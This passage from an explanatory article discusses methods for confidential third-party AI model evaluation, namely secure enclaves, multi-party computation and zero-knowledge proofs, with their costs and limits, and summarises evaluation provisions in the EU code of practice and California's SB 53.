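A coding agent would be harder to test this way than a model that answers prompts. The enclave would have to hold the repository, its tools and the hidden tests while the agent ran commands inside it for hours, which adds software that somebody must check. Trask and colleagues already consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs, and a commercial codebase would add its owner to the negotiations. The largest models also need many connected chips, a setup the pilot did not attempt.

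A working enclave can show that a particular model got a particular score on particular tasks, but not that the tasks were sound or that the score justifies a safety decision. Unless a public log records every run, the owner could also run the test 20 times and publish only the result they prefer. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that the method works only on certain chips and not, for example, on Google's or Amazon's own AI processors.

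### Encrypted computation and mathematical proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, the two owners exchange scrambled data and calculate the result together, without either seeing the other's files. Rajore and colleagues tested this with the same Llama 2 model. Each sample took 12.3 seconds instead of 0.05, and the computers exchanged almost 200,000 gigabytes over 5,153 samples. If the samples were about 100 tokens long, as in their speed tests, an agent reading 100,000 tokens of source code would generate nearly 39,000 gigabytes of traffic. Leading models are far larger. The method also requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights.

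A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it ran a certain model correctly without revealing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that this takes several orders of magnitude more computation than an ordinary run. Another drawback, noted in *FlashProve-Next*, is that the full proofs cover a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, not the exact one that customers use. For long coding tasks, secure hardware is the more practical choice for now, despite the trust it requires.

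### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

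California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far such evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but it does not require outside evaluation or the publication of private tasks. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish.
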